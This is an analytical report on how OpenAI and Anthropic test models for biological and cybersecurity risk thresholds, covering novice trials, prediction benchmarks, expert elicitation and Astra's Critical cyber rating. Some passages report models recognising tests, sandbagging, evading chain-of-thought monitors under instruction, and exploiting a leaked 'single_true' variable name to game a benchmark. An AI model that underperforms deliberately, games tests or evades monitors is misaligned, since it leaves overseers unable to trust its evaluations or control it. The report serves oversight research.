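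OpenAI also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still lack practical skill, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. These were opinions from short sessions, but they suggest that the model would mainly help people between OpenAI's novice and expert tiers.

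A separate trial with novices found no large benefit. The participants were OpenAI contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two 60-minute quizzes, the first with search engines and the second with ChatGPT agent as well. The quizzes covered two known agents, anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax.

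The researchers tested whether ChatGPT agent raised scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations, which they considered a large effect. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, high enough to be fairly good evidence that the effect was smaller than that. These results don't rule out a modest gain. The quizzes were also short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI expected a real attacker to need.

The trial is also not direct evidence for or against the High rating. OpenAI ran it on a pre-release version of the product to test its safeguards, so it measured what a novice could get from ChatGPT agent as the public would use it, not what the underlying model could do.

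### Novices in a laboratory

The research group Active Site was already running a much more realistic trial, in which 153 people had access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

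Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences or engineering, and the rest mainly from the humanities. At least half would probably count as novices under OpenAI's definition, but some of the others may have had too little training to qualify.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. This comparison is close to the one OpenAI makes with its 2021 baseline. Staff graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

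The five tasks together modeled reverse genetics, in which scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practiced measuring small volumes of liquid, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome measure was whether a participant succeeded at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

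Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to estimate the size of any effect on completion with much precision. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The individual tasks suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, this gap in success rates was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%, but that comparison is weaker because it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

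After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. For the three central tasks together, they estimated 1.3 times, with an upper limit of 2.35. Even that upper limit would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 16%.

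AI also helped people get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, all but the final step of assembling DNA. Eight weeks may have been too short for people to turn this progress into finished work, and a determined attacker could take longer. Partial progress still falls well short of OpenAI's threshold.

The completion rate was lower than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial gives good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 greatly improved novices' abilities, but it can't show that they made no meaningful difference. OpenAI's threshold doesn't include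 a number, so we can't tell whether a 1.4-fold increase would meet it.

### Novices at a computer

A study by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio, done at about the same time and with some of the same models, found a much larger effect on written and coding tasks. The study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest.

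The study's headline figure is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but this is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about handling dangerous human pathogens, AI raised the novices' average from 10.4% to 41.3%, again above the experts, who scored 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with AI only on a test of general molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may make AI look more helpful than it is.

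These results come from fewer people than the number of tests suggests. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. They lacked the technical background that OpenAI's definition of a novice requires. Only the 47 people in the coding group were randomly assigned. They had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one task. The large effect on written questions is hard to attribute to chance, but ten people can't represent novices in general.

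The one exception to the pattern was a long virology design problem, on which people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, so they only had to read it, not find it. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help. If providing the paper explains the result, much of AI's value on such tasks lies in finding knowledge, which one would expect to matter most for agents that scientists have already described.

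### Why the results differ

The two studies' ranges overlap slightly when converted roughly to the same scale. The low end of the computer study's range is about a 2.4-fold increase in accuracy, just inside the top of the laboratory trial's range. The best estimates are still far apart, but the two kinds of work differ in ways that probably explain much of the gap.

Laboratory work takes more than the right answer to a written problem, because the person must also carry out the answer by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and start again. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone keep cells free of contamination may teach more than reading how to do it, and the group without AI could watch the same videos. More than half of that group succeeded at cell culture, so AI had less room to help with it than with written questions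 that hardly anyone could answer without AI.

Mistakes also do more harm in a laboratory. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials to participants who knew too little to notice. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have caught these errors, which is one reason Hong and colleagues think trained researchers gain more from AI than novices do. Neither study tested experts with AI, but if Hong and colleagues are right, AI may help most with known agents when the attacker is an expert, a combination for which OpenAI has no level.

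Many novices also used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Practice alone may not fix this, since people who used AI more did no better at cell culture. In the computer study, models working alone often beat the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the average of novices with AI. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with it. The earlier GPT-4o result suggests that it can also understate this.

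### Harmless stand-ins for known threats

Active Site's participants produced an adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease and which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. It was a stand-in for the "known" threats in OpenAI's High threshold, so the trial is relevant to that threshold only if the skills carry over to making those threats.

Some of the trial's results should carry over to dangerous viruses, since people who cannot keep cells alive or assemble DNA with a harmless virus would presumably struggle with a dangerous one. But the trial was easier than making a real biological weapon in that the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Even the few people who completed the central tasks had therefore not shown that they could make a weapon.

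A trial that uses a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous agent could overstate or understate how much AI helps. The internet has plenty of ordinary teaching material about harmless viruses, which made the group without AI more capable. There may be less public guidance on a dangerous agent, which would leave more for a model to add, but the model may also have learned less about that agent. The trial can't separate these effects.

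Known agents also differ. Making a chemical involves none of the virus work in Active Site's trial, and making a toxin is different from growing an infectious organism. Righetti pointed out that an average score can hide such differences, since a model might do very well on questions about one pathogen and badly on questions about another. A model's performance on one agent might be enough to rate it High, even if its average across all known agents was mediocre.

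Written tests can name real agents, as OpenAI's quizzes on anthrax and abrin did, but they measure only knowledge. Laboratory trials can measure practical skill, but only with substitutes for dangerous agents. Simulations also rely on substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run weeks of simulated laboratory work on three "benign proxy organisms". OpenAI treats that test as exploratory and has not yet decided what score would be concerning.

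### The newest models

OpenAI kept its separate High-level tests for the GPT-6.2 models in November 2026. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model specialized in the life sciences and was published 18 days before the GPT-6.2 card, shows the kind of test OpenAI uses for laboratory help. It lists the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a second troubleshooting test called TroubleshootingBench, a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, and a set of virology problems. All four measure how well a model answers rather than what a novice can do with the answers.

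*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower on the High tests than earlier models. Mowshowitz worried that the model might be recognizing tests and deliberately doing badly on them, but he described this as a general concern and had no particular evidence of it here. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had.

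SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently before its release and also found "mixed changes" since earlier models, with no distinct step up in biological ability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2 December 2026). The model made small gains on the two tests closest to known biological agents. It scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and improved modestly on the test about dangerous human pathogens. It did worse than before on general molecular biology and on a test of rare specialist knowledge.

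The level of these scores is more striking than the recent changes. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores nearly three times as high on the Virology Capabilities Test as experts, who average about 22%, and more than twice as high as Zhang and colleagues' novices did with mid-2025 models. But those earlier models already outscored most virologists on the test, and novices who used them at Active Site were still no more likely to complete the central tasks than novices who didn't. Another few points on a written test would therefore be poor evidence that novices can do more in a laboratory. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models, and with more people or more time, would provide much better evidence.

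## How do assessors test for help with novel agents?

Assessors can check a model's answers about known agents against existing scientific work, but they can't do this for a novel agent because nobody has made it yet. Making one to test a model's advice would create the danger that the thresholds are meant to prevent, and even a correct written design could be hazardous. Assessors therefore test parts of the work on harmless material and infer from the results how much a model could contribute to the whole.

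What assessors can infer depends on which parts of the work they choose to test. To prepare for models that might cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, which helped it define five bottlenecks to monitor: coming up with an idea, designing the agent, getting help with laboratory work, getting help with operations, and automating the laboratory. The four tests that decided GPT-6 Astra's rating in September 2026 all concern design. In the GPT-6.2 card two months later, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess Critical biological capability from "additional informational assessments". Its newer tests of ideas and automation are exploratory, so they could inform the rating but not decide it.

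### Four tests of prediction

In each of the four design tests, a model predicts the results of an experiment that scientists have already run, so its predictions can be checked against the actual results. For the three newest tests, OpenAI obtained unpublished data so that a model can't simply recall the answers.

The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics developed the oldest test. It uses adeno-associated virus, the harmless virus that novices tried to produce in the Active Site trial. Changes to the virus's outer shell affect how well it packages its genetic material. Assessors give the model packaging measurements for 5,000 altered shells and ask it to predict the measurements for another 1,100.

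The second test uses SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model receives measurements for about half of 411 variants, each with a single change, and predicts how well the others function. In the third, the model predicts which mammals' cells three little-studied bat coronaviruses could enter. The academics who ran that experiment introduced no new mutations and used stand-in viruses that cannot reproduce. In the fourth, bacteriophages evolve for 30 days alongside plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry, and the model predicts which mutations will appear next.

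| Test | Measure | OpenAI's provisional mark | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus packaging | Rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 function | Share of variation explained, averaged over three datasets | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage and plasmid evolution | Negative log-likelihood, where lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

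GPT-6 Astra did not reach any of the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The model came fairly close to the threshold on virus packaging, a test on which a freely available protein model scores 0.288. It was much further from the threshold on evolution. If OpenAI averages the evolution score over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-6 Astra assigned the mutations that appeared about 1/24 of the probability that a model at the threshold would have.

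OpenAI argues, explicitly for SHP2, that these tasks are more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on them probably can't do the harder work. The models could run code in the virus packaging test and use specialized biological models in the evolution test, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the low scores on those tests.

But the argument holds only if designers need accurate predictions. Sometimes they can instead test many candidates and keep the few that work. Roughly 95% of the Arc Institute's AI-generated phage designs failed, and the project still succeeded. An expert with a good laboratory might therefore get useful help from a model with mediocre predictions. Better predictions would still matter, especially to an attacker working in secret, because each failed candidate uses up time and materials.

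The marks also rest on weaker evidence than those for the High level. At High, OpenAI compares models' results with experts' results on the same kind of question. For the three newest Critical tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the evolution test, and it acknowledges that setting the marks was difficult. A mark chosen this way doesn't show how well an experienced protein scientist would do on the SHP2 task, or whether a model that scored 0.40 would be useful to one. The Critical threshold is about what a model adds to an expert's abilities, but no expert takes part in any of the four tests.

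OpenAI retired two older design tests in the same card, partly because of faults that would be easy to repeat. One test asked the model to pick the protein that binds to a target from five convincing candidates. OpenAI did not tell the model that each set contained exactly one correct answer, but some development versions inferred this from a variable whose name included "single_true". Guessing one candidate per set would then be right a fifth of the time, not far below OpenAI's 30% threshold, although GPT-6 Astra scored zero.

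In the other retired test, AI models designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins, and another AI model graded the designs. A high score could therefore have come from biological skill or from reproducing the grading model's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's designs beat those of a free design program 11% of the time, below the 90% mark.

Models have not improved steadily on these tests. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on SHP2, about the same on virus packaging and coronaviruses, and worse on both retired tests. Mowshowitz found that the GPT-6.2 models made small net progress on the Critical tests. He doubted that they deserved a Critical rating but was "not so confident that they don't".

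A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back on biology tests. But the decision not to rate a model Critical depends entirely on low scores, so undetected underperformance would matter more for that decision than for a High rating, which OpenAI already assigns as a precaution.

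In October 2026, OpenAI also ran the four prediction tests on GPT-Rosalind-6. These tests matter most for specialized models like this one, because the High tests might give little warning of help that only experts can use.

### Hypotheses, methods and a simulated laboratory

A person who wants to make something new must first choose an idea worth pursuing. Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's exploratory tests for GPT-6.2, tests part of that choice. Turner reports that OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics, who had obtained them in 2025 or 2026 and not shared them publicly. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis.

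A model that did this well could save an expert months by identifying bad ideas in advance, but it would be judging ideas that someone else had come up with. Also, 21 results are too few to separate moderate skill from luck. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from below 50% to above 80%, so it might be no better than guessing. The results are also not fully independent if each academic supplied several from the same line of research.

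EUREKA-Bench requires the model to develop and implement a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as predicting protein stability or the interactions between phages and their hosts. Separate grades measure how accurately the method predicts results the model has not seen and how novel the approach is.

Grading accuracy and originality separately makes sense because a model can predict accurately by carefully applying a standard method, or be original by proposing something that doesn't work. Only a high score on both would suggest useful creativity. OpenAI included the test because it thinks open-ended scientific creativity could lead to threatening lines of research that are hard to anticipate. However, the test asks models to invent software, and skill at inventing prediction methods might not carry over to biological agents.

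The third exploratory test, Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory, most closely matches the automation half of the Critical threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its results. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, all without guidance after it started.

Assessors don't have to judge novelty here, because the automation condition covers both regulated and novel agents. It is harder to judge how far success in the simulation would carry over to a real laboratory. Few attackers could match the simulated facility, which was advanced and well resourced, and a simulation contains only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. Since OpenAI has set no threshold for concern, even a perfect score would not change the rating by itself. That is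 reasonable for a first trial of a method, but it leaves the automation half of Critical without a test that has a stated threshold.

SecureBio has also tested whether AI models can build the software that novel work might require. In its ReproBAIT test, an AI agent must recreate a published biological AI tool from scientific papers. A version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards reached 83% of the published tools' performance, and the equivalent version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 78% and 107%, depending on the task. An expert could use a recreated tool on a new problem, even though recreating it is not novel. GPT-6 Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate "designable" proteins within the test's limits on time and computing power. A protein shape is designable if some real sequence should be able to fold into it.

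These results make OpenAI's low prediction scores harder to interpret, because the same model can rebuild specialized biological tools to nearly their published standard and still do poorly at predicting the effects of changes to a virus or protein. One explanation is that published tools come with a description of what counts as success, which a new design problem lacks.

### Two experts and open-ended prompts

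For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without safeguards and see whether they could obtain sensitive, non-public information about existing and novel biological threats. It asked them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might when first looking for dangerous ideas.

The experts worked in a secure environment and shared the details only within the testing group. OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict, quoted by Turner, that the model showed weakness at this kind of open-ended search and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

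The imagined attacker was a novice looking for a novel agent, one of the combinations with no level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI ran the trial anyway, which supports the view that its staff look beyond the wording of the thresholds. It is unclear what rating a bad result would have led to. A dangerous new idea could help experts as well as novices, which would point towards Critical. But the Critical threshold requires help to "develop" an agent, and an idea is a long way from a working agent.

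Using experts to play novices could bias the result in either direction. The trial could overstate the risk from real novices because pandemic scientists can recognize a promising suggestion that a novice would overlook. They would also know if a plausible answer was wrong, whereas a novice might waste a year on it.

The instruction to keep prompts minimal may make the trial understate how much the model could help a novice. A determined person with little knowledge would probably keep asking, follow up on anything interesting and bring in information from elsewhere. OpenAI expects attackers at the High level to rely on persistent probing. The trial also doesn't show how much the model could help experts who use everything they know, which is what the Critical threshold is about. An expert might supply the creative combination and need the model only to work out the details.

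Two testers could have shown that the model was dangerous by finding a single sound and truly novel idea in its answers, but they can provide only much weaker evidence that it is safe. Even if both had worked independently and found nothing of concern, their results would still be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a 78% chance that the next expert would find something. The evidence is stronger than that calculation suggests, because each tester presumably tried many prompts and judged the general quality of the answers. Still, each person's prompts tend to follow their interests, and two pandemic scientists may not think of everything that a toxicologist or a plant pathologist would.

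The secrecy is justified, because a public list of ideas that experts found alarming would help attackers, and even a list of failed ideas could show them where to look. But it means outsiders can't check how long the experts spent, what they counted as novel or how they treated an old idea that only a few people know. OpenAI also chose which part of the report to publish. It could ask trusted outsiders to review the full version, as it already does with the attack scenarios it uses to design High-level safeguards. Until then, the trial is modest evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't readily suggest new threats to people who ask for them in general terms.

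### Anthropic's teams

In its latest published assessment of novel weapons, Anthropic examined what people can do with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

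*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes part of the assessment, which gave participants one of two harmless scenarios, involving either bacteriophages or rare earths (metals used in electronics). Each scenario had 16 participants, who worked in teams and submitted reports. Graders scored the reports on feasibility and other criteria.

A team of phage experts submitted the report with the highest overall score, but no report in this exercise or earlier ones has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for submissions that teams made with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the phage participants and 14 of the rare-earth participants thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

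Mythos 5.2 therefore seems to have saved a lot of time. Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, seven and a half times the 16 hours that participants were asked about. But both figures are opinions, because the participants were imagining how they would have done without a model they had just used, and the graders were estimating the speed of work they had not watched.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, is based on whether a model can take the place of rare experts, not on how much time it saves. A model could do so by supplying one crucial judgment that takes almost no time to make.

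The graders' written findings are more relevant. The graders found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It cited papers only superficially connected to the problem, overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered. A team would rely on a world-leading specialist for these judgments, so the findings support Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold.

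The low feasibility scores support it too, with some reservations. Teams had trouble with the software they used to access the model, and Anthropic attributes some of this to its products rather than the model's abilities, so a better interface might have led to better reports. Teams also had only sixteen hours, far less than a well-funded weapons program would have. And the graders assessed feasibility only on paper. Phages are harmless enough to people that a laboratory could make some of the designs and test them, as the Arc Institute did with its own, which would let graders check their scores against experimental results in at least one of the two scenarios.

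Anthropic has not published a score at which a model would cross CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision for Mythos 5.2 but wants to know what result would have changed it. He says the company typically collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen moderately and then makes a holistic judgment. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions but isn't convinced it would catch a sudden change in advance.

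Two months earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. Mythos 5.2 then did modestly better. If a company is already unsure and each new model improves a little, it needs to decide beforehand how much improvement would be too much. Otherwise, every model can pass because it is only slightly better than the last one.

OpenAI's numerical thresholds are public, so anyone can see whether a model has crossed them, but they apply to narrow tasks that a model performs alone. Anthropic's exercise is much closer to the situation both companies fear, in which capable people use a model on an unfamiliar project, but the result depends on how its graders and managers interpret the reports.

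### Who decides that something is new?

The tests differ in whether anyone has to judge novelty and in what they compare the work with.

| Test | Who judges novelty | Compared with what | Would two judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four prediction tests | Nobody | Laboratory measurements, unpublished in three tests | Yes, because a formula gives the score |
| Bio-Probe | The academics, who know that their results are unpublished | The public record | Usually, though whether a result "supports" a hypothesis can be debatable |
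| EUREKA-Bench | Whoever or whatever assigns the novelty grade | Existing methods | On clear cases, but less often on variations of a known method |
| Sequitur simulation | Nobody | No comparison needed | Does not arise |
| Threat-ideation trial | Two pandemic scientists | Their own knowledge, some of it non-public | Unclear, since another expert would know different things |
| Anthropic's team exercise | Expert graders | Existing scientific work | On clear cases, but less often on variations of existing work |

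Judges would agree most reliably on tests that don't require them to assess novelty. Such tests are poorly suited to a threshold that depends on novelty, but this may be unavoidable, because a test designer can write an answer key only for a result that somebody already has.

Experts are most likely to disagree about the novelty of variations on existing work. Mythos 5.2 rated small changes as more novel than the graders did, and human experts could easily differ in the same way. A specialist who has read every paper on a family of viruses may recognize an idea that a scientist from a neighboring field would consider original. Assessors could measure this disagreement by having two panels score the same reports independently. If the panels often disagreed, a small rise in the average novelty score from one model to the next would mean very little.

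Comparing a model's output with existing knowledge creates a separate difficulty in the threat-ideation trial, where experts looked for non-public information about both existing and novel threats. Suppose a model had described an agent that a secret state program developed decades ago. Whether an expert called the agent novel could depend on whether they knew about the program. The danger to the public would be the same either way, which is a good reason to include both kinds of threat, but including both makes the verdict less useful for deciding whether a model can create something new.

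None of the tests directly measures whether a new agent would overcome existing vaccines, drugs or detectors, although that kind of novelty matters most for the harm OpenAI describes at its Critical level. The evolution test comes closest, and OpenAI chose it partly because predicting the mutations requires some understanding of how a virus stays infectious while evading its host's defenses. But the viruses in this test infect bacteria, whose defenses work very differently from a human immune system primed by a vaccine.

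## How does the cybersecurity threshold use novelty?

The first model that OpenAI rated Critical got the rating for cybersecurity, not biology. The cybersecurity thresholds also use novelty, but they don't mention the attacker's skill.

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (systems with a fair amount of added protection) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

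A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't know about) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

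Both conditions describe a model working alone, so OpenAI doesn't need actor tiers here. They resemble the automation half of the biological threshold, but the cybersecurity threshold has no equivalent of the half about enabling an expert. A model that found zero-days only when a skilled researcher steered it would stay below Critical, however much time it saved. OpenAI does consider skill when it designs safeguards. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, it assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time or money needed by both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations.

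### New to whom?

"Zero-day" is a much clearer term than "novel". The flaw may have been in the code for a decade, and it counts as new only because the software's maker doesn't know about it and defenders have no fix. That makes it close to new to existing defenses, which is the sense of novelty that matters most for the harm at the Critical threshold. It is also fairly clear when the novelty ends, because the flaw stops being a zero-day once the maker learns of it.

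The term "novel strategies" has no such fixed reference point. Most attacks combine familiar steps, so experts could disagree about whether a plan was new, as they could about a variation on a known biological agent. OpenAI's summary of why Astra is Critical closely follows the zero-day condition, so the company didn't have to decide what makes a strategy novel.

Novelty alone doesn't separate High from Critical either. OpenAI explained in a post about cyber resilience that High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, so a High model may already produce something new. Critical mostly adds breadth and independence, with the model developing exploits of all severity levels across many systems without human help. This only loosely fits the framework's general definition of Critical, a "qualitatively new threat vector".

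### Why novelty is easier to check in software

Assessors need to know whether a model could have memorized a flaw, which they can check by comparing the flaw's publication date with the model's knowledge cutoff. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test built from 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs code from web pages. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead.

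OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so the test measured skill without the help of memory. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. People had already discovered these 20 flaws, but during the test Astra also found and used two that were previously unknown, which is direct evidence of the ability that the Critical threshold describes.

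Assessors can also test whether an exploit works. They put the target on an isolated machine, hide a piece of data behind its protections, and see whether the model retrieves it. This harms no outsiders, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how promising the attack looked.

For the most demanding tests, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and confirm results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, using flaws it had discovered itself. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers, who are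 well placed to know whether anyone had reported them before.

An intelligence agency might already have known about one of these flaws and kept it secret. Such secrecy also makes it hard to say whether a biological agent is novel, but it matters less here because attackers can use a flaw the maker has not fixed, no matter who else knows about it.

The words "many" and "hardened" are the more doubtful parts of the finding. OpenAI's published expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results may differ because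 OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 AI agents working under it, whereas Irregular kept it off the public internet. Someone reading the threshold strictly could have argued that Astra fell just short, but OpenAI took the more cautious view.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By 7 August, the company had concluded from a few days of internal testing and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It announced this conclusion the day after reaching it. OpenAI planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

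OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it. The company also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an AI agent, including during training.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a "significant number" of the paused Astra projects were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work had priority. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If it flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

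OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

The released version had stronger safeguards than earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters and monitoring, and it first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, planning to give defenders wider access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt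 legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

One of these protections is monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules, which is somewhat reassuring, though that finding also comes from tests.

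### Did OpenAI halt development?

The framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the company paused only part of the work on Astra.

This could be consistent with the text in two ways. In August, OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and the framework requires extra safeguards during development, not a halt, for a model that is only forecast to reach that level. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had also decided that its safeguards were good enough, so the duty to halt never applied. OpenAI could also argue that it only had to specify suitable controls, and that it did so for each project it allowed to continue.

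Both arguments are plausible, but they leave the rule with little force. A company could avoid ever having to halt by not confirming a Critical rating until its safeguards were ready. A written Critical standard in the framework would also make it easier to judge whether OpenAI complied.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the April 2025 version was still in force when Astra crossed that threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, had already pointed out that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

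The episode is also an imperfect test of the halt rule because OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face breach at the same time. Some of the pauses began immediately after the breach and would probably have happened without the rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were more than a reaction to the breach.

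### The unfinished rewrite

In its 18 August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do. Axios and Constantin both described this as a rewrite. OpenAI's wording is milder, although it did call for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

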